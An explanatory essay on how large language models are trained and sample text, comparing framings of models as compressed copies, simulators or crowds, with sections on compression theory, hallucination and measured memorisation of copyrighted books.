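# Language models as copies, simulators and crowds

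## How a language model learns from text and produces it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers build one by running an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, through a network of adjustable numbers (the weights) and gradually changing those numbers to improve the predictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether to describe the model as a copy of its training text, a simulator of whatever produces text, or a crowd of the people who wrote it. Each description relies on a different part of how the model learns and writes.

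### Tokens and the next-token loss

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training, usually with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that repeatedly merges the character sequences that most often appear together. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, of which most are complete words and about 30–40% are fragments. The model receives each token as an ID number and has no direct access to its letters, which is why, as Barolo explains, models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

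The model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form a conditional distribution, where "conditional" means that they depend on the preceding text. For example, the model might give "Paris" nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is", but divide it among several tokens after "My favourite colour is".

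The training text contains the token that actually comes next at each position. The training software looks up the probability p that the model gave that token and assigns a penalty of −log₂ p bits. The penalty is zero if the model predicted the token with certainty, and it rises by one bit each time the probability halves. Suppose the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the model's probability for the whole passage, 1/64, or 2⁻⁶, so the total penalty of 6 bits is the same probability on a logarithmic scale. (This is also the link to compression.) Training lowers the average penalty, called the loss. The software works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, moves the weight a small step that way, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

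Because the loss is logarithmic, a model minimises its average loss by giving each continuation a probability equal to its frequency in the text, given the context. Suppose a phrase continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. A model that predicts 70/30 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while a model that overstates the more common continuation by predicting 90/10 has an average loss of 1.10 bits.

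A small improvement in a language model's loss can hide a large improvement on a particular task. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Measured with natural logarithms, the loss was 1.97 for the version with 13 billion weights and 1.73 for the version with 175 billion, or about 2.8 and 2.5 bits. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore rose only from 14% to 17.7%, but accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from 9.2% to 94.2%. The loss averages over every token in a huge body of text, and hardly any of those tokens are answers to subtractions.

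### Sampling, temperature and the prompt

To produce text, the software draws a token at random from the model's probability distribution, adds it to the end of the text, runs the model on the longer text, and draws again. This is called sampling, and it is why two runs from the same opening can diverge at the first word.

Temperature is a setting that reshapes the distribution before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the most likely token rises to about 73% and the two least likely fall below 5% each. At 2, the most likely token drops to 37% and the last two rise to about 18% each. As the temperature approaches zero, the software almost always picks the most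 likely token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports testing its models at a temperature of 0.6, sampling only from the top tokens that together held 95% of the probability. So a sample from a deployed model usually comes from a sharpened version of the distribution that training produced.

The opening text, or prompt, also affects what a model writes. The weights stay fixed while the model generates, and only the text it is continuing changes. A model given "Cream the butter and sugar, then" will probably continue with a recipe, while the same weights will probably continue a quarrel if the prompt is "You never told me she'd be there". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story that an early-stage version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed from its opening. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job,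 unaware that he has been trying to get it for months, and he writes her a lukewarm reference.

The model does not look anything up while it does this. GenLaw's *Metaphors*, a short guide to comparisons for generative AI, draws the contrast with a search engine, which queries a database and returns entries from it. A language model has no such access to its training text and can draw only on what training left in the weights. (Chat products that search the web do so by adding the pages they find to the prompt.)

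### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that has only learned to predict the next token of a large body of text. It makes an awkward assistant because it may well continue a question with more questions, as lists of questions are common on the web. One early remedy changed only the prompt. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt with fourteen sample conversations in which a speaker labelled "Assistant" behaves helpfully, followed by the user's request and an empty turn for the Assistant to fill. The model is still only predicting text, but a helpful reply is now the most likely continuation.

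Developers go further and change the weights again, which is called post-training. It determines the traits of the Assistant, the persona whose replies appear in the chat, as distinct from the model that generates them. The recipe differs from company to company, and few publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI has released its full recipe for Olmo 3, including the data and code. Ettinger and colleagues used three stages to post-train the version that reasons step by step before answering.

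The first is training on about 2.3 million example dialogues, each pairing a prompt with an example answer. This uses the same next-token loss as before, but on different text. Other language models wrote most of the answers, mainly the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

The next stage is preference training on 200,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. Training adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In many projects, people or a judging model choose the better answer. The Olmo 3 team instead had a strong model (Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights) write the preferred answer and a weak one (0.6 billion) write the other. They used pairs because further training on the strong model's answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, while the contrast between good and bad answers still improved it.

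The last stage is reinforcement learning, on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a checker scores them, for example by testing whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. Open-ended chat has no such check, so another language model scores those answers. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the software drops the group because there is no difference to learn from. At this stage the model learns only from its own answers and their scores, with no reference text to imitate.

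The 32-billion-weight model scored 66.2% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, after training on example dialogues. Its score rose to 70.7% after preference training and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. When the team ran reinforcement learning for 2,300 steps instead of 750, the score reached 78.1%.

Base models and assistants are less distinct than this sequence suggests. Near the end of base training, Olmo 3 trained on an extra 100 billion tokens, about 57% of them from sources that the team labels synthetic. Those sources include instruction dialogues and worked reasoning from other models, so the base model had predicted a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training began.

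### What the training text contains, and who wrote it

Barolo notes that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose the size and main sources of their training data but keep the detailed composition private. Even companies that release their models' weights often withhold the data. Olmo 3 is one of the models whose training data is public, and its main training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens breaks down as follows.

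| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 2.6% |
| Papers with their LaTeX source | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

Other open recipes look broadly similar. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a much smaller mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of which comes from the web. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens that adds machine-written code exercises and explanations to code written by people. It is not public whether the largest commercial models use the same proportions.

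"The web" here means a heavily edited selection, and developers partly decide how much of the training text each page makes up. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents and filtered out spam, adult sites, repetitive text and languages other than English, which left about 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the pages by topic and quality and chose the mix that gave small trial models the best test scores. That mix had a much larger share of science and software than the web does. The team also dropped the lowest-quality pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

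In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted the pages of a cleaned web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats. The formats cover news articles, product pages, personal blogs, legal notices, customer reviews, song lyrics, forum threads and top-ten lists, and cooking recipes count as tutorials. The Olmo team used the topic labels from this study.

Establishing who wrote the text is harder, because web pages rarely include information about their authors. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) therefore collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites. Organisations ran about three-quarters of the sites. Among the 2.6 million sites by individuals, the largest group of occupations was arts, design, entertainment, sport and media. Most sites whose location the team could identify were in the United States or the United Kingdom. These results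 are a rough guide at best, because the method counts sites rather than words and misses people who write only in other people's comment sections.

Lucy and colleagues also measured whose pages the cleaning rules remove. One widely used set of rules on length, repetition and symbols discarded 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion, probably because shop pages consist largely of pictures and product names. The share discarded varied less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

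A growing share of web pages contains text that a language model wrote or edited. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained such text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. Olmo 3's web text stops at the end of 2024, when the estimated share was around 11%, and much of the text is years older. Models trained on newer crawls will take in more text from earlier models unless developers filter it out.

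### Three framings

A framing is a short description of what a language model is. In the copy framing, a model is a compressed, partly degraded copy of its training text. In the simulator framing, a model has learned the processes that produce text and runs whichever one the prompt suggests. In the crowd framing, a model's output combines contributions from the many people whose writing it learned from.

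Two of these framings can be true of one system at once. A recording of a choir, for example, is both a file of numbers and forty people singing, and the more useful description depends on whether someone is trying to free disk space or fix a flat tenor part. It is more useful to compare what each framing leads a person to expect than to ask which one is real. If the copy framing is right, long passages of training text should come out nearly word for word, at least sometimes. The simulator framing implies that answers will change when the prompt hints at a different author. Under the crowd framing, the spread of a model's answers should bear some relation to the spread of views among the people who wrote the training text. Researchers can check all of these expectations, and a framing that fails in one case may still do well in another.

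A framing can also be accurate and still mislead by what it leaves out. Windows on Theory gives the example of the word "computer", which from the 1700s meant a person whose job was to do calculations. NASA still needed such people into the 1960s. The name was fair for the machine, which did the same work and eventually replaced them. But it didn't indicate what most people would later use computers for, and scientific calculation is now a small part of what computers do.

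## Prediction as compression and the blurry-copy analogy

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), a New Yorker essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, is the best-known statement of the copy framing. It begins with a faulty photocopier.

### Chiang's argument

In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The Xerox machine scanned each page and compressed the scan to save space, storing a single copy of patches of the image that were similar. It treated the three labels as similar, so it stored the first one and printed it three times.

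Lossless compression lets the receiver recover the original exactly, so people use it for text and software. Lossy compression saves more space by throwing some information away, and it is common for photos, music and video. The damage usually shows up as fuzziness or a tinny sound. The photocopier's damage was harder to spot because the wrong digits looked sharp.

Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose the internet for good and wants to keep a copy of the web on a server with 1% of the space it needs. Lossless compression can't shrink text that far, so they use a program that stores statistical regularities in the text instead. The program can't give exact quotations, but it can answer questions with the gist of the original. Chiang thinks this is roughly what ChatGPT is. He compares its paraphrasing to the blur in a lossy copy of an image, which is harder to notice in text because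 the output is always grammatical. He regards its invented facts as compression artefacts, like the photocopier's room sizes, which are so plausible that readers can detect them only by checking the original. He expects a program that rebuilds text after discarding 99% of it to make up a good deal of what it produces.

Chiang also uses the blur to explain why chatbots seem to understand things. A chatbot that rewords its sources looks like a student who has grasped the material, whereas one that answered every question with a verbatim quotation would look like a slightly better search engine.

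One passage in Chiang's essay counts against the blurry-copy analogy. Since 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for losslessly compressing a one-gigabyte sample of Wikipedia, because he believes the best compression requires understanding the text. The zip format compresses the file to about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115. Chiang illustrates Hutter's idea with a file of a million worked sums. He says the most compact way to store it would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could also solve sums that were never in the file.

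He did not think language models had got that far. GPT-3 almost always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only 10% of five-digit sums right, and its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1. Those scores are out of date (Olmo 3 answers over 70% of the questions in a school mathematics competition), but the concession still matters because, if enough pressure to compress can turn a store of examples into a method, describing a model as compressed text doesn't tell us whether it holds examples, methods or both.

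Chiang also wrote that the analogy would no longer apply if models began to produce output as good as their input. A JPEG gets worse each time someone resaves it, so he predicted that OpenAI would try to keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training data. Developers now train on such text deliberately, and other models wrote most of the example dialogues for Olmo 3. Models therefore seem to meet Chiang's condition for some kinds of text, such as worked solutions to problems. Whether they meet it for text in general is less clear, since the Olmo team still took three-quarters of its main training mix from the web.

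### How a predictor compresses text

Beyond the JPEG analogy, language models have an exact mathematical link to compression. Any model that assigns probabilities to the next token can compress text losslessly using arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s that turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1.

The message here consists of the three tokens from the earlier example, which have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens in the vocabulary, giving each a share as wide as its probability. The first token's share is half of the interval, say from 0 to 1/2, and the encoder keeps that half. It then gets the model's probabilities for the second position and divides the half in the same way. The second token gets a quarter of that half, say from 1/4 to 3/8, and the third gets an eighth of what remains,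 say from 23/64 to 24/64.

The final interval is 1/64 wide, the product of the three probabilities. Any number inside it identifies the message. Six binary digits are enough, because every number that begins 0.010111 lies between 23/64 and 24/64. The decoder runs the same model. It finds that the number falls in the first token's share, writes that token down, and feeds it to the model to get the second set of probabilities. It then repeats these steps for the remaining tokens.

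Each token narrows the interval by a factor of its probability p and so adds −log₂ p bits to the code, which is exactly the model's training loss on that token. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, note that the whole code is less than two bits longer than the sum of these amounts, however long the message is. Lowering a model's loss on a text therefore amounts to shrinking the compressed file.

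A compressor can also be used to predict. The less a letter lengthens the compressed file when added to a text, the more likely the compressor rates that letter, so file sizes can serve as probabilities. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary compression program, to continue half-finished photographs in this way, and the results were mostly noise. Being equivalent to a compressor therefore does little to distinguish a language model, since gzip is also equivalent to a generative model, though a bad one.

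The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, then measured how well language models compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. The main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. The figures below give the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
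| LZMA2, used by 7-Zip | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Chinchilla, weights not counted | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla, weights counted | 14,008% | 14,048% | 14,021% |
| Small model (3.2 million weights), weights counted | 17.7% | 216.5% | 228.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech.)

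Chinchilla was trained on text, so its results on images and speech are hard to attribute to memorization, although the team acknowledges that the training data might have included a few encoded files. The model processed each file in separate 2,048-byte chunks. Its predictions improved within each chunk as more of the data entered its context, with no change to its weights.

Chinchilla is impractical as a compressor once its weights are counted, because they take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and the model saves less than one gigabyte. The small model is more practical. The team trained it on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file, and it compressed the whole file better than LZMA2 even with its own size included. On images and speech, however, it more than doubled the size of the data.

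### Compressing with a model and storing text in one

Including the weights in the compressed size is fair when the sender has to transmit them. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes how a training run can losslessly compress its training text without transmitting the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same training program and the same untrained model. The sender uses the model to encode the first batch of text, then trains the model on that batch. The receiver decodes the batch and trains its own copy in exactly the same way. They repeat this for each batch, and at the end the receiver has both the full text and the trained model.

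The total compressed size is the length of the training program plus the model's loss on every batch, measured before the model trains on that batch. If the loss averages 3 bits per token over a trillion tokens, the text compresses to 375 gigabytes, from about 4 terabytes at four bytes per token.

People who describe a language model as a compressed copy of the web often conflate two claims. One is that a model can help compress text losslessly. This is true of any text, including text written after training has finished. But the receiver needs both the model and the compressed file to recover the text, and the file has to contain more bits where the model predicts badly.

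Arithmetic coding does not establish the other claim, that the weights on their own are a lossy archive of the training text. Chinchilla compresses recorded speech to about a fifth of its size, but nobody would call its weights an archive of the recordings.

A model's weights are too small to be a lossless archive of its training text. Olmo 3's larger model takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while its main training mix takes up roughly 24 terabytes at four bytes per token. The weights are therefore about 0.3% of the size of the text. By comparison, Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to about 8% of its original size, not counting the model's weights. Finding out how much of its training text a particular model can still reproduce word for word requires experiments on that model.

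### What a model discards as it reads

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Is Forgetting* that training is best understood as lossy compression. A language model converts each token it reads into a long list of numbers at each layer of the network and makes its predictions from these lists. The team measured what information these internal representations keep.

Their measure comes from the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation keeps whatever in the input helps to predict the output and drops everything else. Let X be the preceding text, Z the representation and Y the text that follows. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that the representation reveals about the preceding text, and I(Y;Z) is the number it reveals about what comes next. An optimal representation minimises

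I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z),

where a higher β puts more weight on prediction and less on saving space. The team scored each model by the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z). A ratio near 1 means that nearly every bit the model keeps about the preceding text also tells it something about the text to come.

The researchers estimated these quantities by running 10,000 samples of web text through each model. Most long passages occur only once, so the estimates use one to four tokens of context. The team also followed three sizes of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, through training. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, the representations at first gained information about the following text. Once the loss began to level off, they lost information about the preceding text and the ratio rose. The 1-billion-weight model went through the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the optimum.

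The team also compared 47 finished models from six families. The ratio correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, while information about the following text by itself correlated at only 0.08. The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions, such as keeping to a word count.

The team judged what was "optimal" against a simpler, looser bound, the line on which the two quantities are equal, because computing the true limit for a full-sized vocabulary was impractical. A correlation across published models also can't establish that better compression causes better scores.

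The larger difficulty for the copy framing is that the study measures what a model keeps of the passage it is reading, not how much of a training document someone could recover from the weights. The findings do support a modest version of the claim, in which training produces a network that discards a lot of its input. But the network's representations keep whatever helps to predict the text that follows, whereas a JPEG encoder keeps whatever makes the picture look like the original. A model could become very good at prediction without preserving a recognisable copy of anything.

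### Invented facts as compression artefacts

Chiang's explanation of invented facts now has a mathematical counterpart. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider facts without any pattern, such as phone numbers, and a model with too little memory to store them all exactly. They prove that under the usual logarithmic loss, the optimal model gives every true fact the same high confidence, and gives that same confidence to a fraction q of the false ones. Forgetting some of the facts, or becoming unsure about all of them, would be a worse use of the limited memory.

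Storing each fact then takes log₂(1/q) bits. With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts about one false statement in a thousand. There are ten trillion 13-digit numbers, so a model that stored 10,000 of them this way would also accept nearly ten billion wrong ones. A stricter confidence threshold would not help, because these wrong numbers score exactly as high as the right ones.

The researchers tested the prediction by training small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model with 2 billion weights on 10,000 random numbers or real ISBNs, the codes that identify books. The models did give some false items the same high confidence as true ones, and they used roughly 12% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates.

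This closely resembles the photocopier's failure, since the errors look just like correct answers. But the proof is about an idealised case in which the model only has to judge whether a statement is on a list of known facts. A chatbot has to compose its answers, and most of what people ask about has some pattern to it.

Compression also can't account for every invented fact. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) distinguishes between errors about facts in the training text that the model stored only approximately and errors about facts missing from that text. Chiang's explanation fits only the first kind. If someone asks for the phone number of a person who appears nowhere in the training text, a wrong answer can't be a blurred copy of the right one.

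### Detail or randomness

A week after Chiang's essay appeared, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected that it described the wrong kind of compression. In *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), he compares a language model to concentrated orange juice. The manufacturer removes water, and the customer later adds different water. On this view, training removes randomness from human writing, and sampling adds new randomness.

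Fortnow makes this precise with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Such a program can have two parts. The first, p, describes a set of texts that includes x. The second picks x out of the set, which takes log₂ m bits if the set has m members. If the set is well chosen, the total comes to about K(x):

|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x).

For a record of 1,000 coin tosses, the first part is tiny, because "a thousand coin tosses" describes the set completely. The second part is 1,000 bits long. Someone with only the description could write a new record just as typical as the old one. Encyclopedia articles are a less extreme case. Many possible articles would explain a topic as well as the published one, which Fortnow treats as a random member of that set. An ideal model would store the description and draw a new member each time. The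 new article would differ from the original but would not be a degraded version of it. He adds that real models fall short of this, partly because no algorithm can find the best description in every case.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure the two parts for a learner with limited computing power. Their rough method uses the training loss curve. The final loss counts as randomness, and the area between the curve and that final level counts as structure the model has absorbed. In the trillion-token example above, suppose the final loss is 2.5 bits per token. About 310 of the 375 gigabytes would then be randomness and about 60 structure. Randomness here includes anything the model has no practical way to predict, such as the access keys in a software configuration file.

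A commenter on Fortnow's post defended Chiang, writing that the "original picture" in the analogy is the knowledge and grammar in the training text, and that the exact wording doesn't matter. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, their work on compressing chatbot answers. Unlike a photograph, which has a definite original, a chatbot's answer usually has no single correct wording. When they had a model restate an answer briefly before encoding it, the compressed size fell by about half.

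The remaining disagreement is over which unpredictable details matter. Fortnow's account works well for wording, because newly sampled wording can be as good as the original. It works badly for phone numbers, which are also random in his sense, because a newly sampled number looks typical but is wrong, just as 14.13 square metres was a typical room size but the wrong one. The JPEG analogy is therefore better for understanding errors about patternless facts, while the juice concentrate analogy is better for understanding how a model can explain photosynthesis without producing a blurred version of someone else's explanation.

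In his Windows on Theory essay on metaphors, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that the weights are tiny compared with the internet and that ChatGPT is in a sense a compressed copy of it. His main objection is that Chiang treats this as the essential fact. Chiang ends by asking what use a blurry JPEG is to people who still have the original, and Barak replies that ChatGPT already had 100 million users. Popularity is weak evidence about what a model is, but it counts against Chiang's suggestion that a model has little use while the web is still available. Barak's GPT-3 example, in which a slightly lower loss came with a very large jump in subtraction scores, is stronger evidence against the emphasis on compression.

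### Stochastic parrots

The copy framing is easy to confuse with the "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced in 2021. In the definition that GenLaw quotes, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". That description includes some copying, but its main claim is about meaning.

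Whether something copies text is a separate question from whether it understands text. A hard disk can hold perfect copies of novels without understanding them, but a student who knows a poem by heart may also understand it. A program that built new sentences purely from rules of grammar would not understand them, even though it copied them from nobody.

A model that recites a page of its training text has copied the page, but this doesn't settle whether it handles meaning elsewhere. An original sentence is evidence against copying, but it is consistent with the view of Bender and her co-authors, whose parrot can stitch old pieces into new combinations. GenLaw notes the same dispute over exams. Defenders of the phrase "stochastic parrot" might attribute a model's passing a bar exam to parroting, while critics such as Piantadosi and Hill (2022) take such abilities as a sign that models do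 understand meaning.

Chiang moves from the claim that a language model compresses text to the claim that its paraphrasing creates an illusion of understanding. The second claim does not follow from the first, because the calculator program in his own example is a compressed form of a file of sums, and it contains the principles of arithmetic.

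## How much training text models store and reproduce

Language models reproduce some of their training text word for word, as we would expect if they were copies of it. The amount varies so much between books that an overall percentage is nearly useless. Researchers also disagree about which outputs prove that a model has stored a text.

### Memorisation, extraction, regurgitation and reconstruction

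Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, define a model as having memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that data. Reconstruction can use any means, including ones that bypass the usual way of generating text. For example, a researcher with access to the weights could search systematically through the most likely continuations instead of sampling one at random.

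Extraction is narrower, because it requires a user to try to get a copy and succeed. In 2023 researchers prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a slightly grainy copy of a photograph of her from the training data. Regurgitation means producing such a copy whether or not the user wanted one. If someone asks a chatbot for a new bedtime story and it writes out a published one, the model has regurgitated the story.

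Both kinds of output are evidence of memorisation, because the copied text wasn't in the prompt and so must have come from the model. A model can also store text that a given way of prompting never brings out. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which stores every page of the books it has scanned but always withholds one page in ten from its search results.

An output can strongly resemble the training data without being a copy of it. When a user asked the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, the pictures clearly depended on earlier images of Vader. But there was no picture of that accident to copy, so Cooper and Grimmelmann count the result as generalisation.

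The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that a model contains the articles people can get out of it, joking that a toothpick contains them too, because someone who measures it precisely enough and decodes the number can find any article they like. But the instructions for measuring the toothpick have to contain the whole article. A model can continue some books, but not others, from the first page, supplying text that was not in the prompt.

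Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, stress that "memorisation" is a technical term and doesn't mean that a model learns like a student before an exam. The term also doesn't settle the legal question of whether a model's weights contain a copy, which courts in Germany and England have answered differently.

### Measuring recall

The standard test gives a model the opening of a passage from its training text and checks whether it reproduces the rest exactly. The older version of this test selects the most likely token at every step and records a yes or a no, so it can miss text the model would often produce. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 100% to 49 tokens in a 50-token continuation, but 40% to the remaining one and 60% to a different token. The test always records a no, although ordinary sampling would produce the whole passage 40% of the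 time. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that this kind of test greatly underestimates memorisation.

The newer approach, probabilistic extraction, calculates how likely the model is to produce the exact continuation. For a continuation of fifty tokens, this is the product of fifty probabilities:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

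Each factor is the probability of the correct token, given the opening and all the correct tokens before it. The software runs the passage through the model once and looks up the probability of each actual next token, as it does in training, so no sampling is necessary.

Small differences in the probability of each token compound into large differences over fifty tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.99, the whole continuation has a probability of about 60%, and a user who sampled twice would probably see it. At 0.9 per token, the probability falls to about 0.5%. At 0.5 per token, which would be a good prediction for ordinary prose, it is about one in 10¹⁵.

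Extraction probability can also be expressed in bits. A 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.1% takes about 10 bits to encode, or 0.2 bits per token. At GPT-3's average loss of 2.5 bits per token, 50 tokens would take 125 bits. A high extraction probability therefore means that the weights supply nearly all the information needed to reproduce the passage.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

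*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 200 whole books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers drew half the titles at random and chose the rest by hand, mixing famous books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested fourteen models from several developers, all of whom had published the weights.

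For each book, the team took a passage of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that the model would continue the first fifty with the other fifty. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the test. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 overlapping passages. The team counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

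The table shows coverage at three stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Pythia is a smaller research model whose training data also included Books3.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
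| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The larger Llama 3.1 model had also memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Continuations with a probability of at least 25% covered 54% of the book. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% even at the lenient 0.1% threshold, though many were above 10%. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3.

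High coverage does not by itself mean that a model can recite a book. The software supplied the correct fifty tokens before each fifty-token piece, so the model's mistakes in one piece did not carry over to the next. The researchers therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one go, starting from the first few words of the first chapter, and Llama 3.1 produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. Researchers have also recovered long passages of training text from deployed assistants.

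The team checked for false alarms in two ways. First, it tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only quotations that appear all over the web, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Second, the team tested the Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the probability of reproducing each continuation was below one in 10¹⁵, except for copyright notices and popular quotations.

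### When a match is evidence of memorisation

That gap is reassuring for fifty-token passages, but much of the research uses shorter ones. A model can easily complete a predictable short phrase it has never encountered. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can make a model output almost any string with the right prompt. A correct answer to a sum doesn't prove memorisation either, since the model may have worked it out.

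Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose settling such cases by running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. They gave Olmo 2, with 32 billion weights, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries dated after it. With ten-token continuations, the model exactly matched 7.5% of the older passages, but it could also be expected to match about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it couldn't have memorised. False positives therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. With fifty-token continuations, the model matched 0.74% of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, which turned out to have a source in the training data.

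Their comparison also exposes a weakness in another method, which counts a sentence as memorised if researchers can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. By this test, Llama 2 had memorised a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But the test gave the same result for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model could not have memorised because it was released years earlier.

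The team then paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They removed passages from the new books that quoted older texts (the new *Hunger Games* novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven"), then used the best remaining score on each new book as the ceiling for what prediction alone could achieve. The ceilings were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the 70-billion-weight model had memorised almost none of *Killer Instinct* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but more than half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%).

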